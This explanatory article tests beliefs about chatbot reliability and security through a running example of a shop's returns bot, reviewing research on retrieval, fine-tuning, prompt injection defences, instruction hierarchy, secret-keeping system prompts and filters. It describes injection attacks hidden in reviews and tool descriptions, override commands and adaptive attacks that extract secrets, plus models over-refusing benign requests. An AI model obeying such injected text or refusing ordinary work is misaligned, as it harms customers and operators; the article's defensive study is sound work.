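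Some mistakes don't come from missing facts. Educative, an online course provider, recommends retrieval both for invented facts and for slips such as miscounting the letters in a word. Kalai and colleagues disagree that retrieval helps with counting letters. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten trials. A model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", and retrieved documents won't help it count the letters. A reasoning model that spelled the word out got the right answer.

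#### The 40 to 60% claim

People often say that retrieval cuts hallucinations by 40 to 60%. A brief search found no study behind this figure, though one may exist. Nexairi Mentis' *Does Retrieval-Augmented Generation Actually Reduce AI Hallucinations?* puts the reduction at 25 to 35%, apparently without a source. Track AI, another website, gives 40 to 60% as the share of development budgets that teams spend on reducing hallucinations and fixing products after release.

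No single percentage could be right for every system. In HalluHard, search cut the average hallucination rate by 50% for Claude Opus 4.5, which is within the popular range, and by 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The effect on Claude also varied by subject, from a 66% reduction on medical guidelines to a 13% increase on coding. A team that wants a number for its own product has to measure it on its own questions.

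The belief that retrieval keeps a model from making things up *holds in part*. Retrieval works best when the documents contain the answer, the search finds the right passage and the model reliably abstains when the answer is missing. Some training material already teaches this. *RAG Hallucination Mitigation* (Kadappa and Gowda, 2026) warns that models fill gaps with plausible text and recommends that the system abstain or pass the question on when it lacks evidence.

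The shop can test the search and the model separately. To test the search, an engineer checks whether it returns the current policy. To test the model, the engineer pastes the right passage into the prompt by hand and checks whether the reply matches it, then removes the passage and checks whether the bot responds that it doesn't know.

### Fine-tuning

Training the model on the shop's files so that it knows the policy without looking it up may make it hallucinate more. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that the more new knowledge the fine-tuning data contained, the more the model hallucinated, according to the summary of their result in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025).

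In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. They asked each model factual questions in several differently built prompts. They counted a fact as known if the model was right every time, and as unknown if it was never right. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other known facts held out of training. They defined a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning.

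In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. Then it began to absorb the unknown facts, and accuracy on the held-out ones fell by about 15 points. The final results for Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, were:

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
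| Ordinary fine-tuning on known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on known facts only | Not applicable | 95.8% |
| Changing only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | About 93% | 91% |

Self-distillation let the model learn the new facts while keeping most of its old knowledge. This method trains the model briefly on known facts, saves a copy, and then continues training with a penalty whenever the model's probabilities drift from the copy's.

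Kaplan and colleagues used invented places to test why learning new facts can damage a model's knowledge of old ones. When they taught the model that "Bergadena", a made-up name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they gave the places random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. New facts seem to interfere with old ones about similar things, rather than filling up the model's memory. A shop that taught its bot about dozens of new kettles might therefore confuse it about the old ones, though the experiment didn't test this.

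The 94.6% also overstates how well fine-tuning teaches facts, because the researchers measured it on the questions they had used for training. It doesn't show that a model trained on a returns policy could answer a customer's question about it. The models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and didn't reason before answering, so the size of the loss in a leading model is unknown.

Fine-tuning is much better at changing how a model responds. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes a widespread view that models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests with known facts, the model learned the format without losing what it knew, which fits this view. They also fine-tuned Qwen on 15,000 instruction-following examples. Its replies won 50.5% of automated comparisons, up from 38.8%, but its accuracy on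 held-out facts fell 7.4 points from its peak. With self-distillation, accuracy fell only 1.7 points and the replies won slightly more often.

The belief that fine-tuning on the right documents keeps a model from making things up is *false* for ordinary fine-tuning, which can make a model less reliable about facts it already knew. Self-distillation removes most of that harm, but it doesn't give the model a policy to check its answer against. The shop could reasonably fine-tune its bot to write in the house style or fill in a returns form correctly, provided it also checks that the training hasn't weakened the model's safety behaviour. The returns deadline should stay in a document that the bot retrieves. If the shop extends the deadline from 60 days to 90, someone can edit the document in a minute, whereas a model that learned the old deadline would need retraining.

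## Do delimiters stop prompt injection?

Retrieval gives the shop's bot the facts it needs, but it also puts strangers' text into the prompt, such as the kettle review that tells AI assistants to promise a full refund. Many engineers would put the reviews between markers and tell the model to treat everything between them as data, not instructions.

Isa Fulford and Andrew Ng teach this defence in *ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers*, a 2023 video course that OpenAI helped to make. As far as Willison knew, it was the first time OpenAI had published a proposed solution to prompt injection. In the course's example, the model's task is to summarize text enclosed in triple backticks, and that text includes an instruction to forget its instructions and write a poem about panda bears. According to the course, delimiters help because the model "kind of knows" that this is the text to summarize.

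When Willison tried the example in May 2023, it worked as the course had promised. He then wrote two inputs that each produced a panda poem. An application could block the first, which contained the delimiter, by stripping delimiters from users' text or choosing a random one for each request. Neither fix would have stopped the second, which contained no delimiters.

### Why the comparison with SQL fails

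Delimiters look like a sound defence partly because something similar works for databases. Suppose the shop's website finds orders by surname, and its code puts quotation marks around whatever the customer types and pastes it into an SQL command. A customer can type a quotation mark to end the surname early, and the database will read the rest of the text as part of the command, which is called SQL injection. The standard fix, which *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) calls a prepared statement, is a query with a marked slot for the surname, so that nothing typed there can change the command.

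A database can guarantee this because its parser applies a fixed grammar to decide what is a command. A model has no parser and has only learned from examples that text between markers usually shouldn't be obeyed. David C therefore warns that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

Removing the markers from a review is therefore less effective than neutralizing the quotation marks in a surname, because the other words in the review still affect the probabilities of the bot's reply. If they didn't, the bot couldn't use the reviews to answer questions.

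A model can recognize which part of a prompt is data and still follow instructions in it. *Prompt injection is not about segmentation*, a newsletter post, describes a prompt to check the grammar of a message between triple quotes. The message was a request for a joke about pirates, and the model told one. The model answered correctly when shown the same prompt and asked which part was the instruction and which was the data.

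### Plain, random and repeated markers

Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested delimiters against prompt injection in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). They wrote 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When asked to summarize the documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed the instruction about 60% of the time. A warning in the system prompt barely changed that rate. Adding delimiters at the start and end of the document, and telling the model about them, cut it by about half.

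Hines and colleagues still advise against plain markers, because an attacker who learns the system prompt can copy them. Random markers solve that problem. An application that picks five characters at random from a set of 32 has 32⁵ possible markers, or about 34 million, and it can pick a new one for every request.

In *I Tested Delimiter-Based Prompt Injection Defense Across 13 LLMs*, the developer Whetlan tested random 128-character markers in about 5,500 cases. Attacks succeeded 39.3% of the time without markers and 10.3% with them. Results varied widely between models. Two older Claude models resisted every attack with or without markers. The markers cut the attack success rate on Grok 3-mini-fast from 68% to zero, but 41% of attacks on Qwen Turbo still succeeded with markers in place. A short instruction to treat the text as data worked better than a longer one explaining the threat.

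One type of attack in Whetlan's test contained the actual random marker, which a real attacker could not guess, and it succeeded 10.7% of the time. Blunt commands to ignore previous instructions succeeded 13.7% of the time, so many of the remaining failures did not involve forging the marker.

Hines and colleagues proposed two stronger methods, which together with plain markers they call spotlighting. Datamarking puts a marker between the words of the untrusted text, so a review would reach the model as "Boils^fast^but^the^lid^sticks". The model gets a reminder at every word of where the text came from. In the summary task, this cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from about 50% to 3.1%. Encoding converts the whole text into another form, such as base64, which uses only letters, digits and a few symbols. This cut the rate to 0.0% for summaries and 1.8% for questions about a document. But GPT-3.5 Turbo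 made mistakes in decoding the text, so it did its ordinary tasks much worse. GPT-4 didn't have this problem.

Hines and colleagues admitted that they didn't clearly understand why spotlighting works. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that one version, which inserts a marker every eight characters, works mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens, so the model is less likely to respond to the words as it normally would. If that is right, the model may not have learned to respect a boundary, and an attack that survives being broken up could still work.

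### Reserved tokens and training

Telephone networks once had a similar weakness because they sent control signals as tones on the same line as the caller's voice. Some callers made free calls by playing the right tone into the phone. Phone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues would like an equivalent for LLMs but see no straightforward way to build one with current architectures.

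StruQ tries to approximate it with three measures. First, it marks the parts of the prompt with tokens reserved for that purpose. Second, a filter removes the text for these tokens from untrusted data, repeating until none is left. Third, the developers train the model on examples, half of which have an extra instruction in the data that the correct response ignores. The other half have no such instruction, so that the model remains useful for ordinary work.

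The developers tested StruQ on two small open-weight models, counting an attack as successful if it made the model print "Hacked!":

| Type of attack | Llama-7B, undefended → StruQ | Mistral-7B, undefended → StruQ |
|---|---|---|
| Most successful handwritten attack | 96% → 1% | 96% → 2% |
| TAP, in which another LLM writes the attack | 97% → 9% | 100% → 36% |
| GCG, which uses the model's internal calculations | 97% → 58% | 99% → 56% |

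StruQ nearly eliminated the handwritten attacks, and the models' ordinary answers stayed about as good as before. But attacks that a program tailored to the model still succeeded more than half the time.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that StruQ's training is incomplete because it shows the model only the right response. A model can write so many different replies that making one more probable does little to rule out a particular bad one. SecAlign trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt. If *x* is the shop's prompt with the malicious review in it, the good reply *y*₊ might be "You have 60 days to return it" and the bad reply *y*₋ "We promise you a full refund". Training minimizes this loss:

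loss = −log σ( *β* log[π(*y*₊|*x*)/π₀(*y*₊|*x*)] − *β* log[π(*y*₋|*x*)/π₀(*y*₋|*x*)] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability from a copy saved before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls the strength of the effect. At the start, π equals π₀ and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the good reply ten times more probable and the bad one ten times less probable, the loss falls to 0.49.

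On newer versions of the two models, already trained to follow instructions, the strongest attack succeeded 89% of the time against Mistral and 97% against Llama 3. StruQ reduced these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign reduced them to 1% and 8%.

In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) used a better attack and reached much higher success rates, 75% on SecAlign's version of Mistral and 57% on its version of Llama 3. They had full access to the models' weights, which an attacker on a hosted service would lack, but SecAlign's developers had also given their strongest attacks that access.

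### Why fixed attack lists flatter a defence

Suppose the shop tests its delimiters against 100 known attacks and one succeeds. The engineer records a success rate of 1%. An attacker who ran the same test would discard the 99 failures and use the one that worked, and if it works reliably, the attacker's success rate is close to 100%. Testing against a fixed list measures the average success rate of the attacks on it, but the shop will face the best attack that somebody can find.

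Attack lists also become outdated, because they contain attacks that worked against earlier models and developers have since trained newer models to resist them. Researchers often use the same lists to design a defence, which can inflate its score further.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested how much this matters. They ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The results for those that separate instructions from data were:

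| Defence | Attack success rate, fixed attacks | Attack success rate, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| StruQ | 2% or less | 100% of the cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

The attackers had plenty of computing power, and the study didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break, so the rates are a poor guide to what a casual user could do. Nasr and colleagues also describe the version of spotlighting they tested as using special delimiter tokens, which makes their result weaker evidence about the encoding version. Human attackers also broke spotlighting, with 265 successful attacks in a contest that had more than 500 participants.

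Later studies found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences for the small model Qwen3-4B. The most successful attack on each defence worked, on average, 21.7% of the time when the attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they were adaptive. This gap may be overstated, because the adaptive tests used only 40 cases that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

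Current models are much harder to attack than 2023 models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that attacks from an earlier public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, then built an adaptive attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes. In each of 100 scenarios, it tried to make a model take an action unrelated to the user's request. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within 320. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each failed in 99 scenarios.

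A deployed product might do better, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model and chose mostly harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse than theft. The result also depended on the attacker's strength. When the weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios within 150 tries, so a team that tested only with that attacker would have missed the vulnerability.

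A test can also fail to find attacks because the attacking program gets stuck. *RAISED* (2026) tested a new defence with an adaptive attack, but in most configurations the program never had a first success to learn from. The paper concludes that this is not evidence of robustness and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

### A small chance, many times

Even a low success rate adds up, as the earlier example of 100 attempts on the shop's bot showed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

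1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. Cutting the rate to 0.5% still leaves that chance above 99%.

The attacker can make those attempts with one malicious review, because it stays on the kettle's product page and the bot may read it every time someone asks about that kettle. If the review works 1% of the time and the bot reads it in 1,000 conversations, the shop should expect about ten false promises of a refund.

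Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate as attempts continued. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance, about 7 scenarios would have remained unbroken, but 24 did. Part of the difference may come from contestants concentrating on some scenarios, but some goals were probably much harder than others. The formula can therefore be too pessimistic about a well-protected action.

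It can also be too optimistic, because attackers learn. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, the attacker had 13 successes after 150 tries and 34 after 320. If every try had the same chance of success, we would have expected about 26 after 320.

### What delimiters are good for

Markers are still worth using because they show the model where a review starts and ends, which makes it less likely to confuse the review with the shop's own policy. They also help when nobody is attacking. Hines and colleagues point out that documents often contain instructions for human readers, which a model may follow by accident. For example, if a kettle manual tells the owner to email a photo of the fault to the manufacturer, a bot that can send email might try to do so.

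Markers also stop many careless attacks, as Whetlan's results show, and they add only a few tokens. David C lists XML tags among the techniques that can make injection harder, but warns customers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it. If the shop uses markers, it should choose random ones and briefly tell the model that the text between them is data.

The belief that delimiters around untrusted text stop prompt injection is *false*. Delimiters lower the success rate of fixed attacks, sometimes by a lot, but attackers who adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. The training behind newer models gives better protection, but even the most resistant model in Kurakin and colleagues' test was successfully attacked in a third of the scenarios.

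### Limiting what an injection can do

The shop can limit the damage from injections that succeed. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a rule for agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a payment system. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. David C passes on a similar rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A stranger who writes a kettle review can't issue refunds, so a bot that has read the review shouldn't be able to either.

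CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, enforces this kind of limit with ordinary software. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a privileged model reads only the trusted request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. A separate program, the interpreter, carries out the plan.

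Suppose a customer asks the bot to email them the deadline for returning their kettle. The privileged model might write this plan:

1. Find the customer's order.
2. Fetch the kettle's product page and the returns policy.
3. Have the quarantined model read both and report the deadline.
4. Email the deadline to the address on the customer's account.

The malicious review can't add a refund to this plan, because the privileged model wrote the plan without seeing the review. But the review could still change the information the plan uses. If step 4 took the email address from the product page, a review could supply a false one. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of information came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy and allows or blocks the call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a changed recipient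 address as an example of what these checks prevent.

Much of CaMeL's protection comes from its policy checks. In the reruns reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on. With them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when CaMeL used the model MiMo-v2.5.

CaMeL can't protect every answer, because the quarantined model still reads the review and might report the wrong deadline. CaMeL also can't help much if the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says, because the attacker's instruction is then part of the task. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were much more vulnerable to injection when users made this kind of request.

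Accounts of how much usefulness CaMeL sacrifices differ. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the cost comparatively modest and expects it to fall as models get better at planning and writing code. *The LLMbda Calculus* instead reports a "utility collapse" with the policies on. *Kairos* (2026) compared CaMeL with Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent can make, using GPT-4.1 on a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks:

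| Design | Attack success rate | User tasks completed while under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies on | 0.4% | 37.0% |
| Progent | 5.4% | 70.2% |

*Kairos* presents a competing defence. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, so CaMeL may do better with a current one. Still, CaMeL's lower attack rate came with a large drop in tasks completed, to barely half as many as Progent. CaMeL can also cost more to run. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version for agents that operate a computer screen used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

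The shop can avoid most of this drawback because its bot has a narrow job. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* considers reliable safety unlikely for general-purpose agents built on current models, but a returns bot needs very few powers. The shop can let only staff issue refunds, so that no review can trigger one. A false promise could still mislead a customer. Since the bot doesn't need reviews to answer questions about returns, the engineer can have the search fetch only the returns policy for those questions, which keeps the malicious review out of the prompt.

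## Can a system prompt or a filter enforce security rules?

The shop's system prompt tells the bot never to promise a refund. Many engineers treat a line like this as a permission setting and expect it to override anything a customer types. Some also put passwords or discount codes in the system prompt, because customers can't see it. Others rely on a filter that rejects incoming messages that look like attacks.

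### How a model learns whose instructions come first

A model reads the system prompt and the user's message as one token sequence, so developers have to train it to give the system prompt priority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above text from tools such as web search.

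The model still had to follow harmless instructions from below the top level. For example, a shop would want its bot to answer in Spanish if a customer asked. To teach the model to follow such instructions, the researchers took requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", split them into parts and placed the parts at different levels. The model learned to respond as if the whole request had come from the developer. To teach it to resist hostile instructions, they had an LLM write messages meant to make the model break the developer's rules. The model learned to answer as if it had never seen those messages, or to refuse if it had no sensible way to continue.

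This training improved resistance to attacks by up to 63% compared with a copy of the model trained without these examples. It also helped against some types of attack the examples didn't cover. It worked much better than a system prompt that listed the priorities and told the model to respect them. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working.

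"The Instruction Hierarchy" compares an LLM that gives all instructions equal priority to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. An operating system prevents this by checking a program's permissions before letting it open a protected file. Training adds no such check to a model and only makes it more likely to follow the system prompt.

### Does the system prompt outrank the user?

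In 2024, a system prompt often failed to enforce its rules when the user contradicted them. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models from that year pairs of contradictory formatting rules, such as at least ten sentences in the system prompt and fewer than five in the user's message. When given only one rule, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the rules conflicted, they followed the system prompt's rule only 10% to 46% of the time, depending on the model.

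The models' default tendencies were part of the problem. When two conflicting rules both appeared in the user's message, all six models tended to write in lowercase rather than capitals, and to write at least ten sentences rather than fewer than five. An engineer whose rule matches one of these tendencies will see the model follow it and may wrongly credit the system prompt.

Newer models do much better. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations, the newest from spring 2026, on 2,323 conflicts. Some were between the system prompt and the user, and others were between the user's request and an instruction hidden in text from a tool. The table gives the share of conflicts in which a model kept to the higher-ranking instruction, averaged so that each type of rule counts equally:

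| Model | System prompt against user | User against text from tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Grok's results show that a bot can keep to its rules when customers try to override them and still follow instructions in a product review, so the shop should test both kinds of conflict.

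Compliance also depended on the rule. On average, models followed a rule to discuss only one topic in 97.1% of conflicts, a rule not to call a particular tool in 89.5%, and a rule to call no tools at all in only 53.2%. An engineer can enforce that last rule perfectly by not giving the model any tools.

Models obeyed rules more often when the system prompt worded them more firmly. In a matched set of direct conflicts, models obeyed a plainly stated rule 78.3% of the time, and 93.2% of the time when the prompt added clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. Warnings about text from tools helped some models far more than others. A detailed warning raised Grok 4.20's score from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2%.

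An LLM judge helped to score 1,103 of the benchmark's 2,688 scenarios. McCauley and colleagues gave the judge detailed scoring rules, and it agreed with human reviewers on all 300 responses they checked. Both precautions matter because *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that judge models tend to rate answers that obey the user above answers that obey the system prompt, and most did worse than random guessing on such conflicts.

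The researchers work for HiddenLayer, an AI security company, and used fixed tests instead of attacks adapted to each model. The results are therefore better evidence about ordinary disagreements between a user and a system prompt than about a determined attacker.

The belief that the system prompt outranks the user *holds in part*. The best models usually give the system prompt priority, but that isn't enough for a security rule, which has to work even when someone is trying to break it.

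### Can a system prompt keep a secret?

Suppose the engineer adds a staff discount code to the system prompt and tells the bot never to reveal it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of arrangement with more than 20,000 attacks. They gave a bot three secrets, including an authentication token, and tried nine configurations, from no defence to several defences combined. An LLM-based attacker sent ten messages per round and used the replies to adjust its next messages. Both the bot and the attacker used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

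Each reply received a leak score from 0 to 1, and each secret in it counted for 0.3. In the extended tests, a defence failed when a reply scored at least 0.9:

| Defence | Round in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Input filter, using fixed patterns and an LLM classifier | 39 |
| Rules in the system prompt, such as never revealing credentials | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 |
| A written statement that the system prompt has priority | 247 |
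| Security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Did not fail in 500 rounds |
| All of these combined | Did not fail in 500 rounds |

The paper gives only one failure point for each defence, so the difference between round 39 and round 49 may be luck. More importantly, short tests can mislead. For the bot with rules at both ends of its prompt, the worst leak had scored 0.05 after 25 rounds and 0.95 by round 277.

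Combining the defences helped even without the output filter. Of 5,000 attacks on that version, 23 produced a leak, and none of them scored above 0.1, which is too low to include a complete secret. Every other configuration without the output filter also leaked something.

Deep and colleagues also tested three models with their usual safety settings and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude's slower result could be due to weaker attacks as well as stronger defence.

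#### What an output filter can catch

The output filter was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations that included it. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would total 30,000.) Six of the seven authors work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems, and the paper recommends validating defences with such tools.

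The result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers detected leaks in much the same way as the filter did. They counted a reply as a leak only if it contained a secret, the bot's name or a run of words from the system prompt. The filter looked for text from the same prompt, so it was almost certain to catch any reply that would have counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the leak count miss secrets that the bot rewords or encodes.

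*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure. It analyzed data from an online game, run by the security company Lakera, in which players try to make a bot reveal a password. A player wins a level only by entering the correct password, so a disguised leak counts if the player can decode it. In late 2024, 15,448 players submitted 279,675 prompts. Some players beat a level that combined a short defensive prompt with a check for forbidden strings. The hardest level added an LLM checker and a longer defensive prompt, and 2.9% to 6.4% of the players who reached it won, depending on the bot's task. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, so the rates may not apply to current models.

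A fixed-string filter is still useful. If the discount code is "STAFF-4471", the filter will block every reply that contains exactly those characters, whatever the customer wrote. It won't block a reply that spells the code backwards.

Filters of this kind are much worse at enforcing a rule about meaning. If the shop blocks the word "refund", the bot can still promise "you'll get your money back". The filter will also block the correct reply, that only staff can approve a refund.

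The belief that a system prompt can keep a secret is false. A shop with a staff discount code, for example, should leave the code out of the prompt and have its order system apply the discount when a member of staff logs in, because the bot can't reveal a code it has never received.

### Does an input filter make an application safe?

An input filter has to recognize an attack before the model replies, but attackers can word the same request in endless ways. A stricter filter misses fewer attacks but blocks more honest users.

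Maiorano (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, measured both kinds of error for a programming tutor. The attackers in this case are students who want complete solutions instead of hints. The test used 369 attacks and 111 honest questions:

| Filter | Attacks missed | Honest questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Maiorano's own filter | 46.3% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta | 38.5% | 3.6% |
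| NeMo Guardrails, balanced setting | 0% | 16.2% |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive setting | 2.4% | 0% |

Maiorano considers NeMo Guardrails unsuitable for tutoring, partly because it blocks so many honest questions. That objection applies only to the stricter settings. The permissive setting blocked no honest questions and missed far fewer attacks than Maiorano's filter. Speed is a better objection, since even the balanced setting took about 1.5 seconds per question, compared with 2.5 milliseconds for Maiorano's filter.

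The percentages are rough, because an LLM helped to write all the questions and only 111 of them were legitimate. A filter that blocked none of those 111 could still have an actual false alarm rate as high as 2.67%. Maiorano's filter missed 25.1% of attacks in English but 73.5% in Portuguese, so a shop with customers in several languages needs to test its filter in each one.

An attack that passes the filter doesn't necessarily succeed. Maiorano took the 171 attacks that the filter missed and sent them to a tutor built on GPT-4.1. The model provider's own safety system rejected 71 of them, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. The test used a fixed set of attacks, though, and students who saw a refusal could try again.

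#### Why most alarms are false

A low false alarm rate can still cause a lot of trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose the shop's bot receives 100,000 honest requests and 10 attacks in a month. Its filter catches 90% of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 1%. It will stop 9 attacks and 1,000 honest requests. The share of alarms that are real is:

(10 × 0.9) / (10 × 0.9 + 100,000 × 0.01) = 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

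More than 99% of the people the filter blocks are honest customers, and one attack still gets through. Catching all ten attacks would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1%. To make half the alarms real, the shop would have to cut its false alarm rate about a hundredfold. At two minutes per alarm, staff would spend about 34 hours a month checking them.

The shop could wait for several alarms before ending a conversation. Pfister and colleagues found that blocking players after three flagged prompts stopped 75% of the attacks that none of the individual defences had caught. If each message independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 1 in 9,000 honest customers who sent ten messages would trigger three alarms. Real false alarms aren't independent, because a customer whose wording triggers the filter once will probably trigger it again.

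How often a defense appears to block honest users also depends on which requests a team tests. Pfister and colleagues compared 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts with 60 harmless prompts they had written to resemble attacks. The share of requests that got through often differed greatly between the two sets. A shop should therefore test its filter on real customer messages, including angry ones about refunds.

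Defensive system prompts can do harm that a count of blocked requests misses. In the same study, they made answers shorter and changed their content even when the bot didn't refuse. A customer asking about a kettle might get a less helpful answer because an engineer added a warning about attackers to the system prompt.

The belief that an input filter makes an application safe is *false*. A filter can stop many careless attacks, but the application has to remain safe when an attack gets through.

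### Why a refusal is not a permission check

Attacks can do more harm when an application can act on a user's computer. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, tested seven applications that connect models to outside tools, including the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. They hid malicious instructions in the tools' descriptions, then made ordinary requests such as adding two numbers. The four attacks were designed to read private files, record the user's activity, create a deceptive link and run a program from the internet.

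The researchers rated 16 of the 28 combinations of application and attack as safe, 7 as partly safe and 5 as unsafe. Cursor was unsafe against all four attacks, and no application was fully safe against all of them. The tests took place in November 2025, so these products may have improved since.

Much of the protection came from the models' refusals. Four applications avoided running the program because the model refused to download it, and Huang and colleagues criticize this reliance on the model in place of isolation and network controls. Changing the model can change an application's security even if its code stays the same. This reliance also makes the applications harder to compare, because most used Claude models while Cursor chose among several. By contrast, two applications resisted the deceptive link because they run in a text-only terminal, which couldn't display one.

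Asking the user to approve each action is a weaker protection than it seems. Huang and colleagues warn that people who see many approval requests start to click through them and may approve a malicious command along with harmless ones. Approval works better if the application asks rarely and shows exactly what it is about to do.

### Which rules belong in code

A program can enforce a rule if checking compliance doesn't require interpreting language. Rules about who may do something, how often and to which account usually meet this test. For example, an application should take a customer's identity from the login, not from the bot, and the database should return only that customer's orders. Then, even if a customer persuades the bot to look up someone else's order, the database won't return it.

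The shop could divide its rules like this:

| Rule | How to enforce it |
|---|---|
| Only staff can issue refunds | The payment system accepts refund requests only from staff accounts |
| Customers can see only their own orders | The database checks the identity from the login |
| The bot can send one email per conversation | The email tool counts messages and rejects any after the first |
| Expensive replacements need approval | A member of staff confirms the item and address before the order system ships it |
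| The bot should never promise a refund | The system prompt states the rule, and an output filter catches the most obvious wordings |
| The bot should be polite and keep to kitchen appliances | The system prompt states the rule |

Some false promises will still get past the output filter. The shop can reduce the harm by showing its refund policy beside the chat and having staff correct false promises quickly.

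Instructions about tone belong in the system prompt because no simple program can tell whether a reply is polite. The best models follow them most of the time, and a rude reply does far less damage than an unauthorized refund.

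## Are longer system prompts safer?

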